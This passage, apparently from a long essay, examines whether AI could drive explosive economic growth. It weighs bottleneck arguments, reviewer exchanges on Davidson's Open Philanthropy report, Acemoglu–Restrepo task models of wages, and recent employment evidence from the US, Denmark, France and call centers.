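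The bottleneck objection has more force once AI can do every task. At that point in *GATE*, the economy can add AI workers wherever they are needed, and no task stays slow for some other reason, such as the time an experiment takes. *GATE* acknowledges that it omits many of the ways products can complement or replace one another. It also omits income effects. If people want more live theater and fewer gadgets as they grow richer, spending will shift toward the slow parts of the economy even if prices don't change.

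*GATE* makes a less noticed assumption that may matter more. It combines labor with physical capital and fixed inputs such as land, using an elasticity of substitution of 1. At that value, a shortage of factories or land slows growth but cannot cap output. The model therefore allows strict bottlenecks between different kinds of work, but not between work and the physical inputs it needs.

Two economists who worked on the simulation have argued that Baumol effects are overrated. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do 50–70%. They then added three obstacles: investors are uncertain about AI, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers can't change tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive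 around full automation.

These results are consistent with strong bottlenecks. At the default elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labor on 30% of tasks would multiply the economy's total labor input by about 1.7, or by 2.5 if displaced workers moved to other tasks. This limited gain produces very fast growth because it arrives within a few years. It arrives that quickly because the simulation sets investment at the level that is best for society, which for AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of gross world product.

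Potlogea and Ho couldn't fully explain why actual investment was so much lower. They also called the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. A simulation this far off in its first years probably leaves out something important that is slowing the real economy. Its prediction about full automation could still be right, but the simulation is poor evidence that Baumol effects won't matter before then.

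### How fast the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti estimate what automation has done for American growth and use the results to simulate the future. They find that across private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. Most growth came from moving more tasks to these fast-improving machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the TFP growth through 2023 would not have happened.

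These figures require an estimate of the share of tasks that machines did in each decade. The estimate comes from a ChatGPT research tool, which listed the essential tasks in each industry and judged when each became automated. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about 80% in 2023. The paper calls the measurement heroic, and the results depend on it. If automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people would be only 0.1 points a year.

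With an elasticity of 0.3, the gains from partial automation look small. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at all the cognitive work that people now do, which the paper puts at a third of GDP, output would rise by less than 20%. Even if 95% of tasks were automated to this degree, output would grow only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. The paper's examples of work that might stay human for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia at night and rewiring an old building.

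In the simulations, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. In the first simulation, automation continues much as it has since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. Full automation eventually leads to explosive growth, but not until the next century. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

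So these economists agree with Davidson about what would happen if machines could do everything. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the two camps' disagreement to weak links, but the assumed pace of automation matters at least as much. In the first simulation, AI automates work about as quickly as tractors and spreadsheets did. If AI could learn most jobs within ten years, growth rates would be very different even with the same elasticity. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this criticism of a later version of the work, whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Charles Jones assumes.

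### Writing software and releasing it

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has changed it more than almost any other kind of work and each stage leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

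The gains shrink at every stage between writing code and publishing a program. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install), because people still had to review the code and decide what to release. The estimated elasticity between what AI produces and the human work that follows is 0.25, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti use.

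The effect keeps weakening after release. In most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, new apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The additional apps may not be very good, or people may need time to find them. Apps also compete for a fixed number of hours in the day, a bottleneck that better programming can't remove.

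This is some of the best direct evidence for the bottleneck objection, but the authors can judge quality only from ratings and downloads, and they have no data on software that companies write for their own use. The study also covers a period when AI could write code much better than it could check it. The authors expect better AI to address the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article on the research. If agents learn to review and release software as well as they write it, the elasticity between AI and human work will matter less, because the process will involve less human work.

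### Full automation and past bottlenecks

The usual reply to the objection is that AI will eventually do everything, so no human bottleneck will remain. This is correct within the models, but Benjamin Jones doubted that it would be enough in practice, because many things don't scale with the number of machines. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but it doesn't get anyone across town faster, and a million more of them would cause traffic jams. Faster travel would require something new. AI might invent it, but science has bottlenecks of its own. If an AI physicist needed a larger particle collider to test a theory, it would have to wait for someone to build it.

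Full automation also has to include services that people value because a person provides them. If parents insist on human kindergarten teachers and fans won't watch robots play football, spending will shift toward those services as everything else gets cheaper. GDP growth could then be modest even while robots built factories very quickly. That would be consistent with Vollrath's view, but it wouldn't reassure someone worried about what the factories were making. Davidson suggested separating the output that people consume from the output that AI systems and robots use, and thought the second could grow at 30% for longer than the first.

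Another reply is that earlier bottlenecks didn't stop growth from rising. Someone in a farming society could have argued that better plows would only make grain cheap and leave everything else as scarce as before. Davidson imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3% a year. One dismisses the idea because growth has never risen by more than a fraction of a percentage point. Jones had used a similar argument against 30% growth, saying that growth had historically risen by only about three percentage points.

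Jones and Tonetti's estimates support part of this reply. Growth continued after 1950 because businesses kept automating new tasks, so each bottleneck was temporary. But growth didn't speed up at all, which is striking if machines went from doing a third of tasks to doing four fifths. The historical record gives good reason to reject the claim that bottlenecks make faster growth impossible, but no reason to think that automating most tasks, rather than all of them, will be enough to cause it.

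### What has changed since 2021

Some of what Benjamin Jones wrote about AI itself is out of date. He saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive functions, and thought this would require major advances in a different kind of AI. Later systems, still based on machine learning, now do a wide range of cognitive work. AI agents can complete a programming assignment without supervision, and AI systems have produced new results in mathematics. Charles Jones and Tonetti gave ChatGPT a job they had considered hiring a team of research assistants to do. Benjamin Jones also compared AI in research to earlier computers, as a tool that scientists use, but that comparison no longer fits fields in which AI finds the result.

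His economic premises have held up better. Experiments still take time, people still want things that AI can't yet provide, and there is little sign so far that AI has sped up growth across the economy. Davidson's reply depended on AI matching the best human experts. Davidson called this a very strong assumption at the time, but it now looks much more plausible.

The objection no longer depends on doubts about the technology. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes a recent essay in which Charles Jones says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and expects its abilities to keep growing very rapidly, but expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that growth can't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

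According to the essay, weak links may also bring forward the dangers of AI while delaying its benefits. To raise output, AI has to improve almost every link in the chain, but an attacker has to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else would add little to GDP, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

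## How funders sought out and answered critical economists

Benjamin Jones and Vollrath made their bottleneck arguments at Open Philanthropy's invitation. The organization asked outside readers to review Davidson's 2021 report and published their comments with his replies. One reviewer put the probability of explosive growth at about zero. Davidson revised the report in response to some criticisms and replied to others without changing its conclusion.

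### Who reviewed the report

Davidson links to eight reviews, all by people who agreed to publication. Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner read the final version. Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel read earlier drafts, and Davidson changed the report significantly after some of these reviews. Charles Jones, Roodman and the researcher Carl Shulman also commented, but the report doesn't link to any reviews by them.

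Five of the eight were academic economists, most of them specialists in growth. Benjamin Jones and Vollrath study growth and innovation. Growiec's *Hardware, Software, and the Future* (2025) models an economy in which people and machines both supply "hardware", which does physical work, and "software", the instructions that direct it. Korinek studies how AI affects the whole economy. Gaggl came closest to labor economics, and mentioned in his review that he and Korinek had been thinking about how to steer innovation toward tools that help workers instead of replacing them. None of the five worked mainly on institutions.

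Trammell, Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner were closer to the funder. All three had contributed to research in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy was closely associated with it. Garfinkel had posted his analysis of long-run growth on the movement's online forum. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists growth models that effective altruists have used to predict the impact of AI, and finds that almost all of them are semi-endogenous. Its examples are Aschenbrenner's paper on existential risk and growth, Davidson's report, and Trammell's own literature review with Korinek. So at least three of the people judging Davidson's approach, Aschenbrenner, Trammell and Korinek, had used it in their own work. Korinek was also one of the academic economists.

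### What the reviewers were asked

Korinek and Vollrath answered written lists of questions. Korinek was asked whether 30% growth by 2100 was sensible to assess, whether the draft had missed anything important, and how seriously to take models fitted to thousands of years of data. He was also asked whether anyone should trust those models before AI can replace workers, and whether Davidson should publish. Vollrath was asked first for his general impressions, then how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people in every task.

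Neither list had a specific question about jobs, adoption by businesses or politics. Reviewers could bring these up as missing considerations, and Benjamin Jones did raise politics. But the economists were mostly asked to test an argument Davidson had already framed in terms of growth theory.

Both lists of questions covered "knife-edge" conditions. Suppose an economy makes everything with machines and always reinvests the same share of its output. If doubling the machines exactly doubles output, growth stays constant. If output slightly more than doubles, growth speeds up, and if output slightly less than doubles, growth slows down. Davidson argued that many models produce constant growth only under an exact condition like this, and that this is a reason to doubt that growth will stay constant until 2100.

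In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek replied that any theory that makes predictions, including Newtonian physics, imposes exact restrictions on the world. He argued that these restrictions should be judged by whether they are plausible and fit the evidence. Vollrath added that the semi-endogenous models economists now use don't depend on one special value. They relate productivity growth to the number of researchers, however that number changes.

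Early in the project, Davidson saw the knife-edge problem as a main reason to doubt steady growth. In the published report, he put it in an appendix, said it was not a core part of the case for explosive growth, and called semi-endogenous models the best explanation of steady growth so far.

### Growth in what?

Korinek first responded to the draft by asking what was supposed to grow. GDP measures final goods, which are what people consume and what businesses invest in to produce more later. A new server farm counts as investment, but the electricity that runs it is an intermediate good, which GDP doesn't count separately. For an AI system running on those servers, though, electricity is more like the food people buy, which GDP counts as consumption.

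He imagined two islands. People live on one and sell oil to AI systems on the other in exchange for services. The AI systems' technology doubles every year, but their services are only a small part of what people consume, and people have to pay more for energy each year. If AI services stayed at 3% of consumption and doubled in quantity every year while everything else stayed the same, human consumption would grow by about 3% a year, roughly as fast as the world economy grows now. The economy on the AI systems' island would nearly double every year.

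Korinek said one of his central scenarios was an AI takeoff in which human-centered GDP stagnates, and he thought human living standards might even fall. This is a serious problem for a funder that worried about catastrophe but had defined transformative AI by growth in gross world product.

Davidson's published notes on Korinek's review don't address the difference between human GDP and AI GDP. He later credited the review with highlighting that difference, in his exchange with Benjamin Jones in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. The report still used gross world product as its measure.

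### Whether the old patterns will hold

Korinek also warned against treating past growth as a law. Growth models summarize many processes that economists don't fully understand, so nobody knows how long the models will stay accurate. He compared economic growth to the evolution of animal size. Life stayed single-celled for billions of years, then larger organisms evolved, and eventually dinosaurs. Someone who extrapolated that trend could have predicted animals tall enough to reach the moon. Vollrath made a similar point using his daughter's weight, which tripled in her first year and would have reached 2.7 billion pounds by age 18 if it had kept growing at that rate.

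Korinek thought the industrial revolution was a structural break, a change in the underlying relationships of the economy. He gave some weight to steady growth continuing, some to accelerating growth, and a significant amount to neither. AI that could replace workers would be another structural break, so economists can't use past growth to predict when it will arrive. They could see it coming in the data only if labor had been getting steadily easier to replace, and he found no clear sign of that.

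He still thought growth models were useful for identifying what to look for. Growth can accelerate if doubling all the inputs that the economy can accumulate more than doubles output. Economists can watch whether the economy is getting closer to that condition, even if they can't predict when it will be met.

Davidson liked this formulation and rewrote the report around it instead of labor and capital, the focus of the draft. He also clarified the difference between exogenous and endogenous models, and acknowledged that all growth models might leave out something important. These changes improved the argument, but none of his notes on the review mentions changing a probability. In the published report, he even uses distrust of growth models as a reason to keep considering explosive growth, though Korinek's warning applies just as much to forecasts of faster growth. He argues that someone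 who doesn't understand why growth rose in the past shouldn't rule out another rise.

### Tenfold or three percentage points

The report argued that growth had risen tenfold before, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, had some precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold. If it was once zero, it has risen infinitely, and the same reasoning would make infinite growth seem plausible. In every case, the rise is about three percentage points. Jones concluded that growth had risen by three points before, but never by anything like 30.

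Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the starting rate, and said this made him less inclined to rely on it. But he replied that economists in 1600 would have been wrong to rule out 3% growth on the same grounds. He also suggested using only starting rates that societies had sustained for several consecutive doublings of world output.

This rule prevents the ratio from becoming infinite. At 0.3% a year, output doubles in about 230 years; at 0.03%, it takes about 2,300. In Davidson's data, growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so output had time to double at least twice at each rate. At 0.001%, output would take about 69,000 years to double once, several times longer than the whole record.

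However, the rule works only for total output, and Jones was talking about income per person, which barely rose for most of history because better technology mostly supported more people. Davidson made this point himself later in the exchange. In his theory, total output is the right measure because AI systems would add to the workforce as population growth once did. For someone who doesn't accept the theory, the history of living standards contains only one large rise in growth, from a rate close to zero, which is little evidence about the size of the next one.

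The historical argument also relies on very old data. Davidson tested this by fitting Roodman's model and his own adjusted model to shorter and shorter records. The adjusted model starts from the recent growth rate and assumes that each further doubling of output will change that rate by a proportion drawn at random from the past.

| Earliest data used | Median year of explosive growth, Roodman's model | Median year, Davidson's model |
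|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Davidson concluded that the prediction of explosive growth by 2100 holds without data from before 1300. That is true of the median predictions, but Roodman's model poorly fits the records that start in 1300 or later. Davidson's model gives at least a 10% chance that explosive growth never happens, whichever record it uses.

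The predicted dates are much later when the data don't span the industrial revolution. When Davidson fitted Roodman's model only to data up to 1600, the median year was 2951, and with data only from 1800 on, it was 2213. Growth rose within both periods, but too slowly to reach 30% this century, so the early dates come largely from the jump between them. One would expect this if the industrial revolution was the kind of structural break that Korinek described.

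Garfinkel was just as skeptical of this evidence, though he was closer to the funder than Jones. He found very little sign of smooth acceleration before the industrial revolution and considered the early data highly unreliable. Davidson did his own, shorter analysis and reached a different conclusion, but listed the disagreement as a subject for further research.

Jones also thought 30% growth itself was hard to imagine. By his figures, income would rise roughly a thousandfold in 25 years, though at exactly 30% a year it would rise about 700-fold. The average American today has about 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation, so a thousandfold rise would require the economy to produce ten times all the gains in human history within a generation.

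Davidson replied that much of past progress had gone into supporting more people, which a comparison of incomes leaves out. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% annual growth would produce roughly as much progress as the last 100 years at 3%. Jones conceded he might have overstated the comparison, but said the duration mattered a great deal, because a century at 30% would multiply income by 250 billion.

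Jones was more open to a single decade of such growth. This was a larger concession than it may seem, because even a few years of growth above 30% would meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

### Whether explosive growth would follow

Davidson estimated a chance of more than one third that explosive growth would follow if AI could replace human workers. Vollrath put the chance at about 0% for output and about 20% for productivity. His estimate for output was lower partly because he expected the slowest-improving products to hold back the average, and partly because he thought people getting rich so quickly would work less. If productivity rose by 30% a year and a third of that went into wages, pay would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much at 35, even without a promotion, and could retire or work 15 hours a week.

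Davidson replied that shorter hours wouldn't reduce output if AI and robots did the work. Vollrath thought this would probably be true eventually, but that people might also stop wanting more machines. "How many robot servants can one family use?" he asked. Davidson suggested that the robots could work on medical research instead, and Vollrath agreed that the demand for better health might have no limit.

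By the end of the exchange, Vollrath was still sure that productivity would eventually level off, but he was open to this happening at 100 or 1,000 times today's level, decades or centuries from now. At 30% a year, output would rise a hundredfold in about 18 years and a thousandfold in about 26, so a limit that high would allow many years of explosive growth. Shifts in demand could still keep growth below 30% before then, but his later answers are hard to reconcile with a zero probability of explosive growth.

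Vollrath also accepted the mechanism at the center of the funded models. He reasoned that if the stock of AI doing research grew by 20% a year, while the number of human researchers could grow by only 2%, productivity might grow about ten times as fast, even though ideas were getting harder to find. But growth that is ten times as fast isn't necessarily explosive if the initial rate is low. With the standard estimate of φ, research effort that grows by 20% a year supports technology growth of about 6.5%. Sustaining 30% technology growth would require research effort to grow by more than 90% a year.

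Gaggl was more sympathetic. He thought AI might take over the production of ideas completely, and when asked about 30% growth he said "why not?" He was less sure how long it could last. He took $4 billion a year, about the recent annual increase in Bill Gates's wealth, as a rough upper limit on what a person could consume. Average income would reach that level in 46 years at 30% growth, compared with at least 600 years at 2%. Beyond that level, more output might have little purpose.

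This limit is probably too high, because a rise in someone's wealth isn't consumption. Vollrath made the same point about Jeff Bezos, who reinvests most of his income. If people ran out of things to buy at $1 million a year, average income would reach that level in about 14 years, which would still be more than long enough to count as explosive growth.

Davidson told Jones and Vollrath that AI could raise output enormously just by giving everyone the living standards of today's rich. He estimated that this could raise average income a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% growth. Vollrath called world inequality a good counterargument to his own view. Jones was not persuaded, since poor countries lag behind partly because of governance, and Davidson acknowledged that research on AI and growth doesn't address governance.

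Jones, Vollrath and Gaggl reviewed the final version, so their comments could do little to change it. Vollrath did prompt one edit. He thought the report treated accelerating growth as the default, which skeptics had to argue against, when the default should have been the 1–4% growth of the modern era. Davidson had meant to present two possible defaults, one based on the last 150 years and one on the last 10,000. He revised the abstract to make this clearer but didn't adopt Vollrath's default.

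The reviewers had concentrated on the part of the question Davidson had studied least. He put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, but wrote that he had spent "very little time thinking about this issue". He was optimistic because people would have huge incentives to remove obstacles, and only one country would need to succeed. He also noted that some businesses already grow by 30% a year and that biological populations can grow faster than that.

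These examples show that such growth is possible for some things, but they are weak evidence about the whole economy. A fast-growing business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole can't do. The figure of one third is therefore mostly a judgment. Davidson told a reader that it also assumes civilization doesn't collapse, from AI or any other cause.

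### The 2018 survey of experts

For expert opinion, Davidson used Christensen's 2018 survey, the most comprehensive he could find on growth to 2100. On average, the experts expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They were 90% confident that average growth would stay below 5%, which was consistent with a 9% probability of explosive growth. Davidson thought it unlikely that they gave it so high a probability, because their answers fitted a bell curve that put the chance far below 1%.

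He gave three reasons for caution. Few economists specialize in such long forecasts, and the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. They saw only twentieth-century growth data and nothing about AI. They were also not asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

Another reason for caution is that the survey asked about average growth, and a short burst of explosive growth has little effect on an 80-year average. If income per person grows by 2% in every normal year, one year at 30% raises the average to only about 2.3%. Five such years raise it to about 3.6%, and ten to about 5%. The forecasts are therefore strong evidence that the experts didn't expect a decade or more of explosive growth, but weaker evidence that they didn't expect a few years of it, which would have met Davidson's definition.

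None of his three reasons for caution applied to the reviewers. Most of the economists among them specialized in growth, all of them had read about the historical acceleration and AI's possible role, and they were asked directly about the extreme outcome. If lack of information explained the low forecasts in the survey, informed economists should have been more open to explosive growth. Gaggl and Korinek were, although Korinek doubted that it would appear in human GDP. Jones still considered 30% growth very unlikely and said Davidson's probability was substantially higher than his own intuition, while Vollrath started with a probability of zero.

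Open Philanthropy picked the four reviewers, and four is far too few to estimate what economists in general would think. But Jones and Vollrath show that economists can know the argument well and still reject its conclusion. Later work directly on AI by economists such as Moll and Imas also includes forecasts well below explosive growth.

Davidson's report lists "Why do experts rule out explosive growth?" as a question for further research, along with what those experts would make of his arguments. Jones and Vollrath gave part of the answer in their reviews. They accepted much of his account of how ideas and automation affect growth, but doubted that rapid progress in some areas could produce equally rapid growth across the economy.

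### Criticism of later work

Some later criticism came from readers who hadn't taken part in the 2021 review. Davidson went on to write a report for Open Philanthropy about takeoff speeds, or how quickly AI might go from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. One of these readers, Kannegieter, wrote a report with five arguments for longer timelines and presented it to Davidson, who encouraged its publication. Davidson was evidently still willing to have his work criticized in public, but this time the critic had approached him.

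Erdil and Besiroglu thanked Korinek and Shulman for feedback on their 2023 review of explosive growth. Both had also advised on Davidson's report. Korinek was a sensible choice because he knew the economics and had already raised serious objections. But consulting the same people again makes it less likely that someone will question an assumption they all share.

A more distant critic objected to the method itself. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), written after someone asked its author for an opinion, calls Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's useful thought experiments but considers their methods limited. Korinek had similarly told Davidson, before the 2021 report came out, that he valued the questions it raised more than its answers and doubted that growth models could predict when AI would transform the economy.

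## What labor economics models and how much of it entered funded work

Open Philanthropy mostly asked its reviewers about growth. Labor economics is more concerned with workers, who can lose out when machines raise output but reduce the need for labor. The standard tool for studying this is a task model that Acemoglu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo.

### How automation can raise output and lower pay

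Total wages equal output times labor's share of income, so they fall if the share shrinks faster than output grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain changes in the demand for labor mainly through three effects:

growth in total wages ≈ productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

The displacement effect is the fall in labor's share when machines take over people's tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in output from doing those tasks more cheaply, which increases the demand for people in the tasks they still do. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Computers, for example, eliminated typing pools but created work for programmers. The full formula also includes shifts between industries that use more or less labor, and firms' responses to changing prices.

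Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 100 machines and ten tasks. Each worker or machine can do one unit of any task it is capable of. Output is the geometric mean of the ten amounts, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 and each task earns a tenth of all income. At first, machines can do only four of the tasks. They do 25 units of each, while workers do 16.7 units of each of the six tasks that need people. Once machines can also do a fifth task, 20 units of every task get done.

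| Situation | Tasks people do | Output | Total wages | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 of 10 | 19.6 | 11.8 | 60% |
| Machines learn a fifth task | 5 of 10 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| The same, after owners buy 63% more machines | 5 of 10 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 50% |
| The same, with the original 100 machines and a new task for people | 6 of 10 | 21.0 | 12.6 | 60% |

Automating the fifth task raises output by 2% and cuts wages by 15%. The productivity effect is small because the machines are no better at the task than the workers were. Wages would stay the same if a machine could do about five times as much of the task as a worker, so automation is worse for workers when the machines are less productive.

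The third row shows why the loss may be temporary. Each machine now earns 28% more, so owners have a reason to buy more machines. If they keep buying until a machine earns what it did originally, wages end up 8% higher than at the start. An economist studying growth over a century can mostly ignore how long this takes, though it matters a great deal to the people involved.

In the last row, a new task replaces one that machines used to do, and people are twice as productive at it as at their other tasks. Wages recover without any more machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that new tasks of this kind always raise the demand for labor and labor's share of income.

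Their analysis of American industries attributes slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer displacement and reinstatement from changes in each industry's labor share that prices can't explain. The method is reasonable, but they could be mistaking other changes, such as changes in union strength, for changes in tasks.

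### Which questions each model can answer

The simple task model shows how a given amount of automation affects wages and labor's share of income. With several kinds of workers, it can also show who gains and who loses. If machines take over the tasks of junior accountants, for example, senior accountants may earn more. The model takes the pace of automation as given, so it can't show whether AI would speed up research and lead to more automation. A growth model is better for asking whether gross world product could grow by 30% a year.

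Everyone in the example above keeps a job because wages can fall. If they can't, perhaps because of a minimum wage or because employers don't like to cut pay, firms will employ fewer people instead. A model therefore needs assumptions about how pay is set before it can predict unemployment.

Labor and growth models overlap. Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate came from a task model, and Nordhaus's growth simulation also calculated wages. But most growth models in the funded work treat labor as a single input, so they can't show one group of workers gaining at another's expense.

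### What the funded models borrowed

The funded work adopted the idea from labor economics that automation is a growing set of tasks done by machines. Epoch AI's *GATE* uses this idea, as does the weak-link model of Aghion and colleagues that Davidson discussed. New tasks for people played a much smaller part in the funded work. Davidson noted that in the weak-link model, a new task can only reduce output.

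This happens because the model treats every task, including a new one, as essential. If the elasticity is 0.5 and output is a sum over tasks instead of an average, ten tasks with 20 units each give an output of 2. Adding an eleventh task, also with 20 units, lowers output to 1.82, even though the first ten tasks still have 20 units each. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new task instead replaces an older, less productive one, so output rises.

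Omitting new tasks makes little difference to predictions about full automation, because a machine that can learn any job can also learn the new ones. But new tasks could delay full automation. Suppose that each year machines take over 10% of the tasks people do, while new tasks for people replace 2% of the tasks machines do. People's share of tasks will then level off at about 17%. Without new tasks, it would fall below 1% within 44 years. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, that 17% is enough to limit output.

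The funded models can be right about what happens after full automation and still predict it too early. Their timing would also be right if AI learned new tasks as quickly as people invented them. Nobody knows whether it will, and the history of tractors and spreadsheets is a poor guide because each could do only a few things.

### Wages when machines can do everything

In the example economy, people keep five tasks while the number of machines rises from 100 to 1,000. Output reaches 63 and total wages reach 32, because the added machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines can also do the last five tasks, output rises to 110, but total wages drop back to 10 because a worker now adds only as much as one more machine would. Further machines will raise output without raising wages.

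Rising wages do not guarantee high wages later. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages collapse if machines can eventually do every task, and can collapse earlier if automation outpaces investment. Wages in the model can keep rising if there is no limit to the complexity of tasks people can do.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker might cost about $15,000. If the chips last five years and investors want a 10% return, that is about $4,000 a year before electricity. In an explosively growing economy investors would want much more, and at a 40% return the cost would be about $7,400 a year. Employers would have little reason to pay a person more than roughly that for work the AI could do equally well. The estimate leaves out robot bodies, so physical work would probably pay better for a while.

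Scarce land or energy could push wages lower still. Matthew Barnett discussed this possibility in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay Epoch AI published in January 2025. The Trammell–Korinek survey, whose 2020 subtitle included "output growth, wages, and the labor share", also covers models in which people gain new tasks. So some researchers close to the funders took wages seriously, but these works had less influence on the central forecasts, which were about when transformative AI would arrive and how fast the economy would then grow.

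### What the employment data show

The best-known American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

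Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

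Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Dismissals didn't rise, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. The task model would predict this pattern if AI displaces some workers and makes others more productive. Explanations based on interest rates or remote work don't predict it as naturally.

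Education is the biggest complication. In a related comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, the gap for young workers was about 18 percentage points. It shrank to 9 points after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also have caused this, since it's good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, and in that case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In a summary of the revised study, the three economists describe their results as patterns that can't establish how much AI caused.

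In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) rules out effects of chatbots on earnings or hours larger than 2% after two years. It links surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours, and compares changes over time among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots to different degrees. The surveys covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). According to the University of Chicago, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* extends that result to early-career jobs.

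The Danish study also found that employers gave people new tasks, which included overseeing AI, producing content with it and connecting it to other systems, according to the university's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. New tasks are the part of the Acemoglu–Restrepo model that the funded work mostly left out. The study doesn't show that they offset displacement, since it found no net change in hours or earnings for them to explain. Two years may also be too short for either effect to show up in pay.

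Data on unemployment are also reassuring so far. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the main American household survey and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when people who wanted a job but weren't looking were counted as unemployed. This can be consistent with the ADP results, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop isn't unemployed.

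*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found the same pattern of reduced hiring as the ADP data. It reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. Firms that use AI heavily don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

Call centers are the clearest case of an entire occupation shrinking. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, tracks headcount at the end of each quarter since 2009. Worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight of the 70 quarterly readings, and in none before that. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or declined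 while other office work kept growing.

Of the call center workers in these countries who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7–13%. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. A growth model with one kind of labor would not capture these changes, because all these people still have work.

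Revelio's comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the Danish study because it relies on timing and has no data on which call centers adopted AI. AI could also move jobs between countries. In a Fortune article on why the AI boom hadn't displaced call center workers, the economist Emma Harrington says better language tools may make it easier to trade labor across borders. That would help workers in India and the Philippines at the expense of those in richer countries.

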